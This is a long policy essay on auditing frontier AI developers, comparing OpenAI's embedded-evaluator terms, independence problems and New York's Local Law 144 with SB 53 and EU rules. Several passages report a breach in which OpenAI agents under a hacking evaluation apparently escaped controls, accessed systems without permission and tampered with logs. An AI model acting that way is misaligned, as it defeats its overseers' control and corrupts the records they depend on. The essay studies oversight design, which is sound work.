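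The best unit to audit therefore depends on what the developer claims. If it says a model falls below a capability threshold, an evaluator should test that model. If it says it can control the models it uses internally, the evaluator has to examine the company, including models it hasn't released and the people who can stop a run. Frontier developers make both kinds of claim, so they need both kinds of audit, but the schedules can differ. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between.

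They accept that individual audits may stay narrow as long as auditors together cover everything. For that to work, somebody has to keep track of what no auditor has examined. A developer that can advertise every audit it passes has little reason to draw attention to the gaps.

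## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that picks its own auditor can pick one who is unlikely to look into the gaps. An auditor can also be independent of a company in some respects but not others. The company can influence an auditor by choosing them, paying them, approving their staff, deciding whether to invite them back, or punishing them and the company employees who help them. For example, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit takes no payment for the assessment it agreed to carry out from December 2026, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends.

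### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment that the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran there with the state's pollution regulator. Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

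For two years, Duflo and colleagues changed the system for a randomly chosen half of nearly 500 factories:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent technicians back to a random sample of factories to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that were close to the technicians'.

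The other factories kept the old system, in which auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported about 7% of these factories as over the limit, but about 59% were over it in repeat measurements. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The factories they audited also cut pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

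Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. So the false readings under the old system were probably due more to the terms of the job than to incompetence.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the payments or the re-checks. The re-checks worked because a technician could measure what came out of a chimney and compare it with the auditor's reading, but nobody has an instrument that shows whether a model is deceptive.

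### What happened in other industries

*Outsider Oversight* draws on the Gujarat trial to argue that companies ideally shouldn't select or directly pay their auditors. The paper, which Raji wrote with Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho of Stanford University, compares audit systems in fields such as finance, food and health care. Much of its evidence is less formal than the trial but agrees with it. For example, car owners who can choose an inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and they are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that failed them.

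An auditor may also go easy on a company because she hopes to sell it something else. Arthur Andersen earned consulting fees as well as audit fees from the energy company Enron, and many people think this contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Emissions testing stations with more services to sell were also more likely to pass cars that should have failed. But in one study of expert reports on takeovers, the hope of further business didn't affect the quality of the reports, though it may have lowered the experts' fees.

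Anthropic's list of outside evaluators includes the consultancy Accenture. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more business to lose by offending Anthropic than METR or SecureBio, the nonprofits on the same list, would.

Familiarity can make auditors lenient too. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. The evidence for rotating auditors is mixed, because a new auditor needs time to learn how the company works. This problem is worse for embedded evaluators, who need months inside a developer to understand its systems and by then may be friendly with the people they are assessing.

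*Outsider Oversight* proposes an oversight board, inspired by the one the United States created for auditors of public companies after Enron collapsed. It would sit inside a public agency or be a separate public-interest institution. The board would monitor auditors, decide what audits should cover and perhaps vet the people who get access. It could also make auditors rotate, discipline those who broke its standards, and bar them from selling other services to the companies they audit. A regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditors, and a central fund could pay them.

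Some evidence supports this model. Inspections by the US board improved financial audits, partly because weaker auditors left the market. In every system in the survey where the company picks and pays its own auditor, someone at least accredits that auditor. Accreditation for frontier evaluators is still only a proposal.

Raji and her Stanford colleagues concede that their survey is selective. They also note that the parts of an audit system may depend on one another, so access to a company might help only if the auditor is independent enough to use it.

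### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to promise to host embedded evaluators. On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. He promised the evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI then began to set the terms for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that by September 22 the company had published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gave OpenAI time to fix problems before publication.

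On November 16, OpenAI announced its first four embedded evaluators. The access differs a good deal from one to another:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints (versions saved during training), relevant code and training data, available reasoning, flagged behaviour |
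| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints from that run, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of alignment | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which neither company has publicly defined |

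Apollo's staff will stay for four months and Transluce's for six weeks. METR can set its own priorities within its one training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't settled what it will cover.

OpenAI sets stricter rules about conversations with its employees than about its models. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce can also speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder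 of the AI safety group Nightingale, says the other two evaluators don't seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

OpenAI also reviews each person Transluce wants to send, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI has this power over staff in many cases. OpenAI needs some of this power because a developer has to know who is handling its models and secrets. The conflict-of-interest check is harder to defend because it lets OpenAI help decide who is independent enough to assess it.

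If Transluce wants more access, it can ask, and OpenAI decides. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise a concern with the committee directly. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The list lets readers judge whether the refusals mattered, though it won't get Transluce the missing information.

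Goodfire's role is different, since OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. thezvi also says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, the work is closer to a second-party audit than to independent oversight, though it may still make the models safer.

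### Employee-like access

Critics mostly accept that the four evaluators are credible and their projects worthwhile, but object that the access falls far short of what Altman promised. Von Arx points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

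thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This may be the most important gap. An evaluator can learn a lot about a training run from its records, but to find out whether managers overruled an objection, she needs to talk to the person who objected.

*Outsider Oversight* describes a precedent for companies controlling auditors' interviews. It cites an analysis of audits in which PricewaterhouseCoopers, an accounting firm, missed several major violations. The researcher blamed this partly on managers who had screened the information and interviews before the auditors got them.

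OpenAI replies that it is giving evaluators deep access to the tools and models most important for checking its main safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. She also said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

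This reasonably answers the complaint that the first projects are small, since a company that has never had outsiders working in its offices for months might sensibly start with six weeks and a short list of names. But it doesn't answer the complaint about who decides. If OpenAI doubles the access it grants next year and still rules on every request, the evaluators will know more but depend on the company just as much.

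### Three dismissals

Employees who talk to evaluators can also risk their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers the previous week: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He says OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

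Balesni says that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denies sharing any. The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak freely, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

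OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their letter, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. In the same statement, the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. Five weeks later it announced the four agreements, so it didn't use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, which Korbak and Balesni had feared it would do.

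Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three allegedly mishandled, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might tell an evaluator something she needs to know but that company policy forbids him to share.

Whoever is right, the dismissals probably make the November rules less effective. Suppose an OpenAI engineer who isn't on the approved list wants to tell Apollo about a problem. He knows Apollo will have to involve OpenAI before they can discuss it properly, and that OpenAI recently fired a colleague whose job was to talk to METR. He may well keep quiet, and Apollo won't know it missed anything.

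### The Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, had tried to set terms before the agreements were signed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18, has more than 100 signatories. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Ho of *Outsider Oversight*, and several senior people at evaluators. The letter sets out five conditions, and Transluce published enough about its terms to allow a comparison:

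| The Forum's condition | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The evaluator has editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on its findings | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| The company embeds several evaluators with different expertise | Transluce is one of four |
| The evaluator can be open about its methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the board | Transluce has published its terms and can go to a board committee, but can't publish results about unreleased models |
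| The evaluator has protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Transluce mentions no such protection |
| The evaluator has access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | Transluce says that it doesn't |

Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later his organisation accepted terms that fell short of it. Accepting was probably sensible, because Transluce could learn something useful in six weeks and nothing by refusing. But it shows how little bargaining power evaluators have, since a developer can usually find another evaluator, while only OpenAI can give access to an unreleased OpenAI model.

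The letter's protection from retaliation also covers only evaluators. The letter calls for "candid and direct one-on-one communication" with relevant staff but proposes no protection for employees who speak candidly. After the October dismissals, this looks like a serious omission.

The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest and complete a checklist, including whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors, so readers can see the terms on which they worked. But evaluators fill in the checklist themselves, whereas the board proposed in *Outsider Oversight* would have the power to discipline them.

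### Donors, job moves and future access

Evaluators that refuse developers' money need other funding, which for many of the Forum's members comes from charities. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that this makes the conflict of interest indirect rather than removing it. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that in turn fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if an oil-funded charity paid for inspections of BP and Shell.

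The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks many people would, given who funds the field. He expects some to reply that the donors have put their stakes into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold their shares, but says the structure matters more than individuals' intentions.

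His argument is stronger on public trust than on actual bias. He doesn't show that a donor has changed a finding, and it isn't obvious which way donors would push. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report, while one who gives out of fear of human extinction might prefer an alarming one. The same person could easily have both motives. Readers should therefore know who funds an evaluator, but they can't assume that the funding biases its reports in a particular direction.

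In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds a gap in the AEF-1 checklist, which covers evaluators' current jobs but not recent ones or job offers. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but his old job doesn't appear in the report's checklist.

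Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures for the job talks, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. Still, disclosure shouldn't depend on a careful evaluator making up for a weak question. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before a paper was submitted. AEF-1 could easily copy this rule, which would require disclosure without disqualifying anybody. AI developers may also provide some protection, since the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

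AEF-1 is also lenient about rival developers. It requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or even still holds the stake. If Anthropic still holds the stake, it has a financial interest in a company that is studying the internals of its main competitor's models.

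The objection about future access is the hardest to address with a checklist. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report partly because he wants the company to invite him back. Similarly, METR and Redwood admitted that their fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had affected how they wrote their report on the Hugging Face breach.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows how this could happen without anybody asking for a favour. The two intend to follow the six-week pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details. OpenAI will see the first report before publication, perhaps while they are still negotiating the second assessment. This may not affect what Transluce writes, but that would have been easier to believe if they had signed a contract for both assessments before the first began.

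### Assigning evaluators from outside

In Gujarat, random assignment removed this pressure because a factory couldn't reward a lenient auditor with another job or punish an honest one by hiring somebody else. Whether it could work for frontier models depends partly on the supply of qualified evaluators, who are few and can't easily replace one another. Most competent technicians can sample a chimney's emissions, but a random draw might assign Goodfire, which studies models' internals, to an assessment that needs Apollo's experience testing models for scheming.

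A board could avoid this problem by making a separate random draw for each subject. Suppose six organisations can test for deception. The board excludes two because their staff recently worked for the developer, and a third because one of the developer's competitors has invested in it. Drawing from the remaining three, or even from two, is enough to stop the developer from choosing its auditor. If only one organisation is qualified, assignment offers no protection, and the board would have to rely on long contracts and guaranteed funding instead. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further, at least until more evaluators have trained.

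Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Developers won't want to open their systems to people they haven't vetted, and a draw that moved evaluators from one developer to the next would expose them to several companies' secrets. The board could ask developers to vet named people in advance and object to anyone who posed a security risk, but it would rule on the objections itself. It could also keep evaluators at one developer for a year or two before the next draw, with a gap before they moved to a competitor. That would limit the spread of secrets but give evaluators more time to become friendly with their hosts.

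The other parts of the Gujarat reform need fewer evaluators. Developers could pay into a central fund, which would then pay evaluators a fixed fee whatever they found. This would work even with only three evaluators, and would make the field less dependent on donors.

A board could also re-check some of the work. If it repeated one assessment in five, chosen at random, and always noticed softened findings, an evaluator who softened her findings in five assessments would have a 67% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67). In practice, the chance would be lower. The team repeating an assessment could confirm that the records supported the report and rerun some of the tests, but a model that fooled the first team might fool the second. In such a small field, the teams might also go easy on each other because their roles could be reversed next time.

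Central payment looks fairly easy to copy, and random assignment and re-checks could work in a limited form. But none of these measures works if a developer can refuse its assigned evaluator. The factories in Gujarat were legally required to submit an audit, whereas OpenAI's agreements are voluntary. Evaluators could refuse to work outside such a scheme, but in November they preferred limited access to none.

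## Audits required by law

A law can require a company to accept an auditor. New York City was the first government to try this with commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion software audited for bias every year and to publish the results. Most people who have studied the law think it works badly, although nobody knows how many employers are breaking it.

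### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that uses methods such as machine learning or statistics to score, classify or recommend people. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening them for a job or a promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, decided in its final rules that a tool meets this test only if the employer does at least one of three things:

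- It relies on the tool's output and considers nothing else.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached some other way, such as an interviewer's.

Suppose two employers buy the same hiring tool. One bases 60% of its decision on the tool's score and 40% on an interview. The other gives the score 40%, the interview 45% and references 15%. Only the first employer needs an audit, though a low score could easily cost an applicant the job at either. In *Auditing Work*, a study based on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) report that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt.

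Employers have to commission the audit, even though most lease their tools from vendors. The city has authority over employers with jobs in New York, but most vendors are based elsewhere.

The law requires an independent auditor, defined as one with no financial stake in the tool's success or the employer's results. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there. An audit can therefore be independent under the law and still be a second-party audit in the sense used here.

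The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which the pymetrics auditors had agreed to leave out. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the overall median. The law doesn't cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city also largely left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

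The employer then posts a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless some other law requires it.

An employer that breaks the law can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation.

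Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.3, as long as the employer publishes the ratio. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so the published ratio could help somebody sue.

### What the ratios leave out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all the Local Law 144 audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They concluded that the audits were inadequate evaluations of bias, partly because the required measures often didn't match how employers used the tools.

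Using the median as the cutoff causes one such mismatch. Imagine that 100 men and 100 women take a test, and that 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.48 ÷ 0.52 = 0.92, which looks fine. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 14 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.06 ÷ 0.14 = 0.43.

Missing data can matter just as much, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.9. It also selects 20 of another 200 applicants who didn't give their sex. If all 200 were women, the tool selected 245 of 700 women, or 35%, and the true ratio is 0.7. That is the worst case, but nothing in the audit rules it out. Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data and found that many of the audited tools could be violating the four-fifths rule.

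Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is reasonable because a ratio based on six people means very little. But the groups left out are mostly Indigenous people, so they learn nothing from the audit, no matter how many years it is repeated.

Employers that use the same vendor's tool may pool their data for an audit if each contributes some. This gives the auditor a bigger sample, but a good average can hide one employer's bad record, as it hid individual positions in the pymetrics data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data requirements and data reliability among the law's problems. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm that built software to automate these audits, so they had reason to notice what the law left undefined.

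### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 Cornell University students to look for audits the way a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students worked through a list of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The team then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case it had missed something.

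Eighteen employers had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had done both. The count of notices is probably low, because an employer can send them after somebody applies and the students didn't apply. The sample was also mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is less informative about warehouses or restaurants.

It is tempting to conclude that 373 employers broke the law, but an employer could have had no audit on its website for any of these reasons:

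- It didn't use such a tool.
- It used one but gave more weight to something else.
- It had never heard of the law.
- It was still looking for an auditor.
- It had an audit and was hiding it.
- It had posted the audit where the students couldn't find it.

An employer without a published report may be breaking the law or may have a lawful reason, such as not using a covered tool, and an outsider can't tell which. Compliance with the publication rule was 100% if only the 18 employers with reports used covered tools, but 6% if 300 did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

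Employers' replies didn't settle the matter. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

Later counts are also low. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% of these companies used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. The gap suggests that some required audits may be missing, but much of that software might only store and sort applications, which the law doesn't cover.

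The published audits are also a poor guide to the unpublished ones. In the Cornell sample, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing industry told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then chose not to publish the results.

Suppose 100 employers use covered tools and half of the tools fail their audits. All 50 employers with passing tools publish their audits, but only two of the 50 with failing tools do. A reader would find 52 audits, 96% of them showing a pass, and might conclude that hiring software in New York was nearly free of bias. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers behaved this way, but their data are what one would expect if employers did.

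An employer with a bad audit result has good reason to hide it. At one violation a day, the maximum fines total $547,500 a year, and if the chance of having to pay them is 1%, the expected cost is under $5,500. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to the EEOC and to every rejected applicant's lawyer. A company lawyer could easily conclude that breaking the city's law would cost less than complying with it.

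A pass mark wouldn't remove this incentive, and might strengthen it, because a failing employer would then also lose the use of its tool. It would help more if the city received every audit directly, whatever the result. At present each employer posts its own report, and nobody keeps a central collection. Gerchick and colleagues saw employers replace one year's audit with the next at the same web address, and one report disappeared before they had saved a copy.

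### One problem or seventeen

The department relies mainly on complaints to find violations. But an applicant usually learns about a tool from the employer's notice, so an employer that ignores the law completely is less likely to attract a complaint than one that complies badly. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY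 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but when the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where the companies had posted the results. The department hadn't used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

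This comparison is good evidence that the department's checks were weak, but it is less useful for estimating how many employers break the law. The 17 were potential violations, and one company could account for several. The companies also came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. The review therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply, and it couldn't show how many of the employers that had published nothing should have done so.

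The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That may be true, but a department that waits for complaints, and loses most of them, would see little evidence either way. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including handling complaints better and using technical experts. Citing a lack of resources, it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding offenders without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state had identified.

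Wright and colleagues say that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the department may enforce the law proactively but rarely does. These claims may refer to different activities. The department needs no special power to read employers' websites and ask an employer why its site shows no audit, but the law doesn't expressly let it inspect a company's software to check the answer.

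The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026).

### Finding the developers

Local Law 144 has four faults that a law on frontier models could repeat. Employers decide whether it covers them, the city waits for complaints, vendors hold data that auditors need, and nobody has to act on a bad result.

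The first should be easier to avoid with frontier models. Thousands of employers in New York might use a hiring tool, and an outsider can't see how much weight each gives to a score. Only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks, and they announce their models publicly, so a regulator could easily contact all of them.

Lawmakers can also define coverage by facts that are hard to dispute. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. To hide that it is covered, a developer would have to lie about a number, while a New York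 employer can avoid an audit by saying that it also values interviews.

The discretion can return later, though, when somebody has to decide whether the law covers a particular model or event. SB 53 clearly applied to OpenAI, but according to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face breach wasn't one of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report.

The law has four kinds of these. Two require a death or injury, one after theft of or tampering with a model's weights and the other after a loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. The breach met none of these conditions.

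The fourth kind, which comes closer, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation, and Goyal and colleagues treat this exclusion as one of the limits that kept the breach outside the law.

I think this last point is open to argument. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, but it hadn't asked the agents to escape its controls or tamper with logs. A lawyer for the state could say that the exclusion therefore didn't apply, and OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the agents had shown no materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer judges this first, and if it decides that an incident doesn't count, the state may never hear about it. As with null compliance for hiring tools, a regulator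 that has received no reports can't tell whether there were no incidents or developers had decided that the incidents didn't count.

A simpler rule would make developers report every case in which a model gets into a computer system without permission, whether or not it happened during a test. Regulators would receive some trivial reports, but they could filter those out themselves.

### Complaints about a frontier model

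A rejected applicant at least knows that she was rejected, but most people who might be harmed by a frontier model have nothing to complain about until the harm happens. A regulator that waited for complaints would therefore hear mainly from companies that had been attacked and from developers' employees. Those companies may not know whose model attacked them, as Hugging Face didn't in July, but the developer's employees often would.

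SB 53 protects employees who work on assessing or managing serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would need some other legal protection. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, this gap is important. A law that requires audits could fix it by protecting employees who answer an auditor's questions.

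### Who has the data

New York requires employers to arrange an audit, but they often can't supply what the auditor needs. Vendors have the training data and know how the tools work, but the law doesn't require them to help. Groves and colleagues found that auditors had enormous difficulty getting data from both employers and vendors.

A frontier developer has the model, the training data and the records of its own tests, so it can give an auditor access to them if a law requires it to be audited. A hospital or bank that had built a product on somebody else's model couldn't show an auditor the model's activations. If lawmakers put the duty to be audited on the hospital or bank, they would repeat the problem in New York, where an employer can't show an auditor a vendor's code.

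Even when the data are in one place, an auditor may not get to see them. SB 53 doesn't require developers to admit an auditor. It requires large developers to describe how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, and a developer could lawfully answer that none were. Developers that sign Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, agree to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models and to give these evaluators appropriate access. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

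The code has two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The developer makes this judgement first, and regulators may later question it. It can also skip the evaluation if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

### A shortage of auditors

That second exception matters because qualified evaluators are scarce. Auditing a hiring tool requires honest records and fairly simple arithmetic, yet Groves and colleagues found wide disagreement in New York about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and identified four roles that auditors saw themselves as filling. Evaluating a frontier model may require knowing how to bring out a hidden ability, read a model's activations or judge a plan for growing a virus.

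These audits wouldn't take an enormous number of people. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or two years of one person's work. If each of a dozen developers had one such assessment a year on each of the four main dangers that evaluators test for, the field would need about 96 full-time specialists (12 × 4 × 2). An accounting firm could hire that many people in a month. But people who can do this work can also get jobs at the developers, and if a law required audits next year, only those who are already evaluators would be available to do them.

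The counter-case is partly right, because frontier developers are few and easy to find, which makes the coverage problem much smaller than in New York. But under a rule like the European one, developers can legally go without an audit if they can't find an auditor. If every developer looks for a deception specialist in the same month, most will be able to say truthfully that they couldn't find one. Staggering the deadlines would help. So would having a public body confirm that nobody was available, since developers can't be relied on to search hard.

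Requiring audits also attracts people who aren't good at them. New York created a market for audits before anyone had agreed on who was qualified to do them. Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed ways to address this problem. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, which would let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Enrolment makes auditors easier to trace but doesn't show that they are competent. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get a defence in some lawsuits over harm. That would encourage developers to seek audits, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

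### Acting on the result

An employer in New York can keep using a tool that fails the four-fifths rule after posting the audit report. The rules for frontier models are a little stricter. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under the European code, a developer commits to releasing a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. In both cases, the developer largely writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Violations of a vague framework are harder to prove than violations of a precise one, so a developer takes on more legal risk by being precise. Similarly, an employer that publishes a failing ratio takes a bigger legal risk than one that publishes nothing.

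The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has weaker terms than either. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk only embarrassment. Goyal and colleagues note that proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies. If Congress adopts such a requirement, its value will depend a lot on whether developers must act on an auditor's bad findings.

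The lightest useful duty would be for a developer to say in writing what it will do about each of an auditor's findings. The developer could disagree with the auditor, but a regulator could hold it to its answer.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year, at their own expense. It was written for companies such as Facebook and Google, which are more like frontier developers than like a New York employer because they are few, rich and very complex internally.

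On paper the Act avoids most of the faults in Local Law 144:

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on coverage | The employer, in practice | The European Commission, for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| How regulators find violations | Mostly from complaints | The Commission can open its own investigations and demand information |
| What the auditor can see | Whatever the employer and vendor agree to share | The company must give access to relevant data and premises and answer questions |
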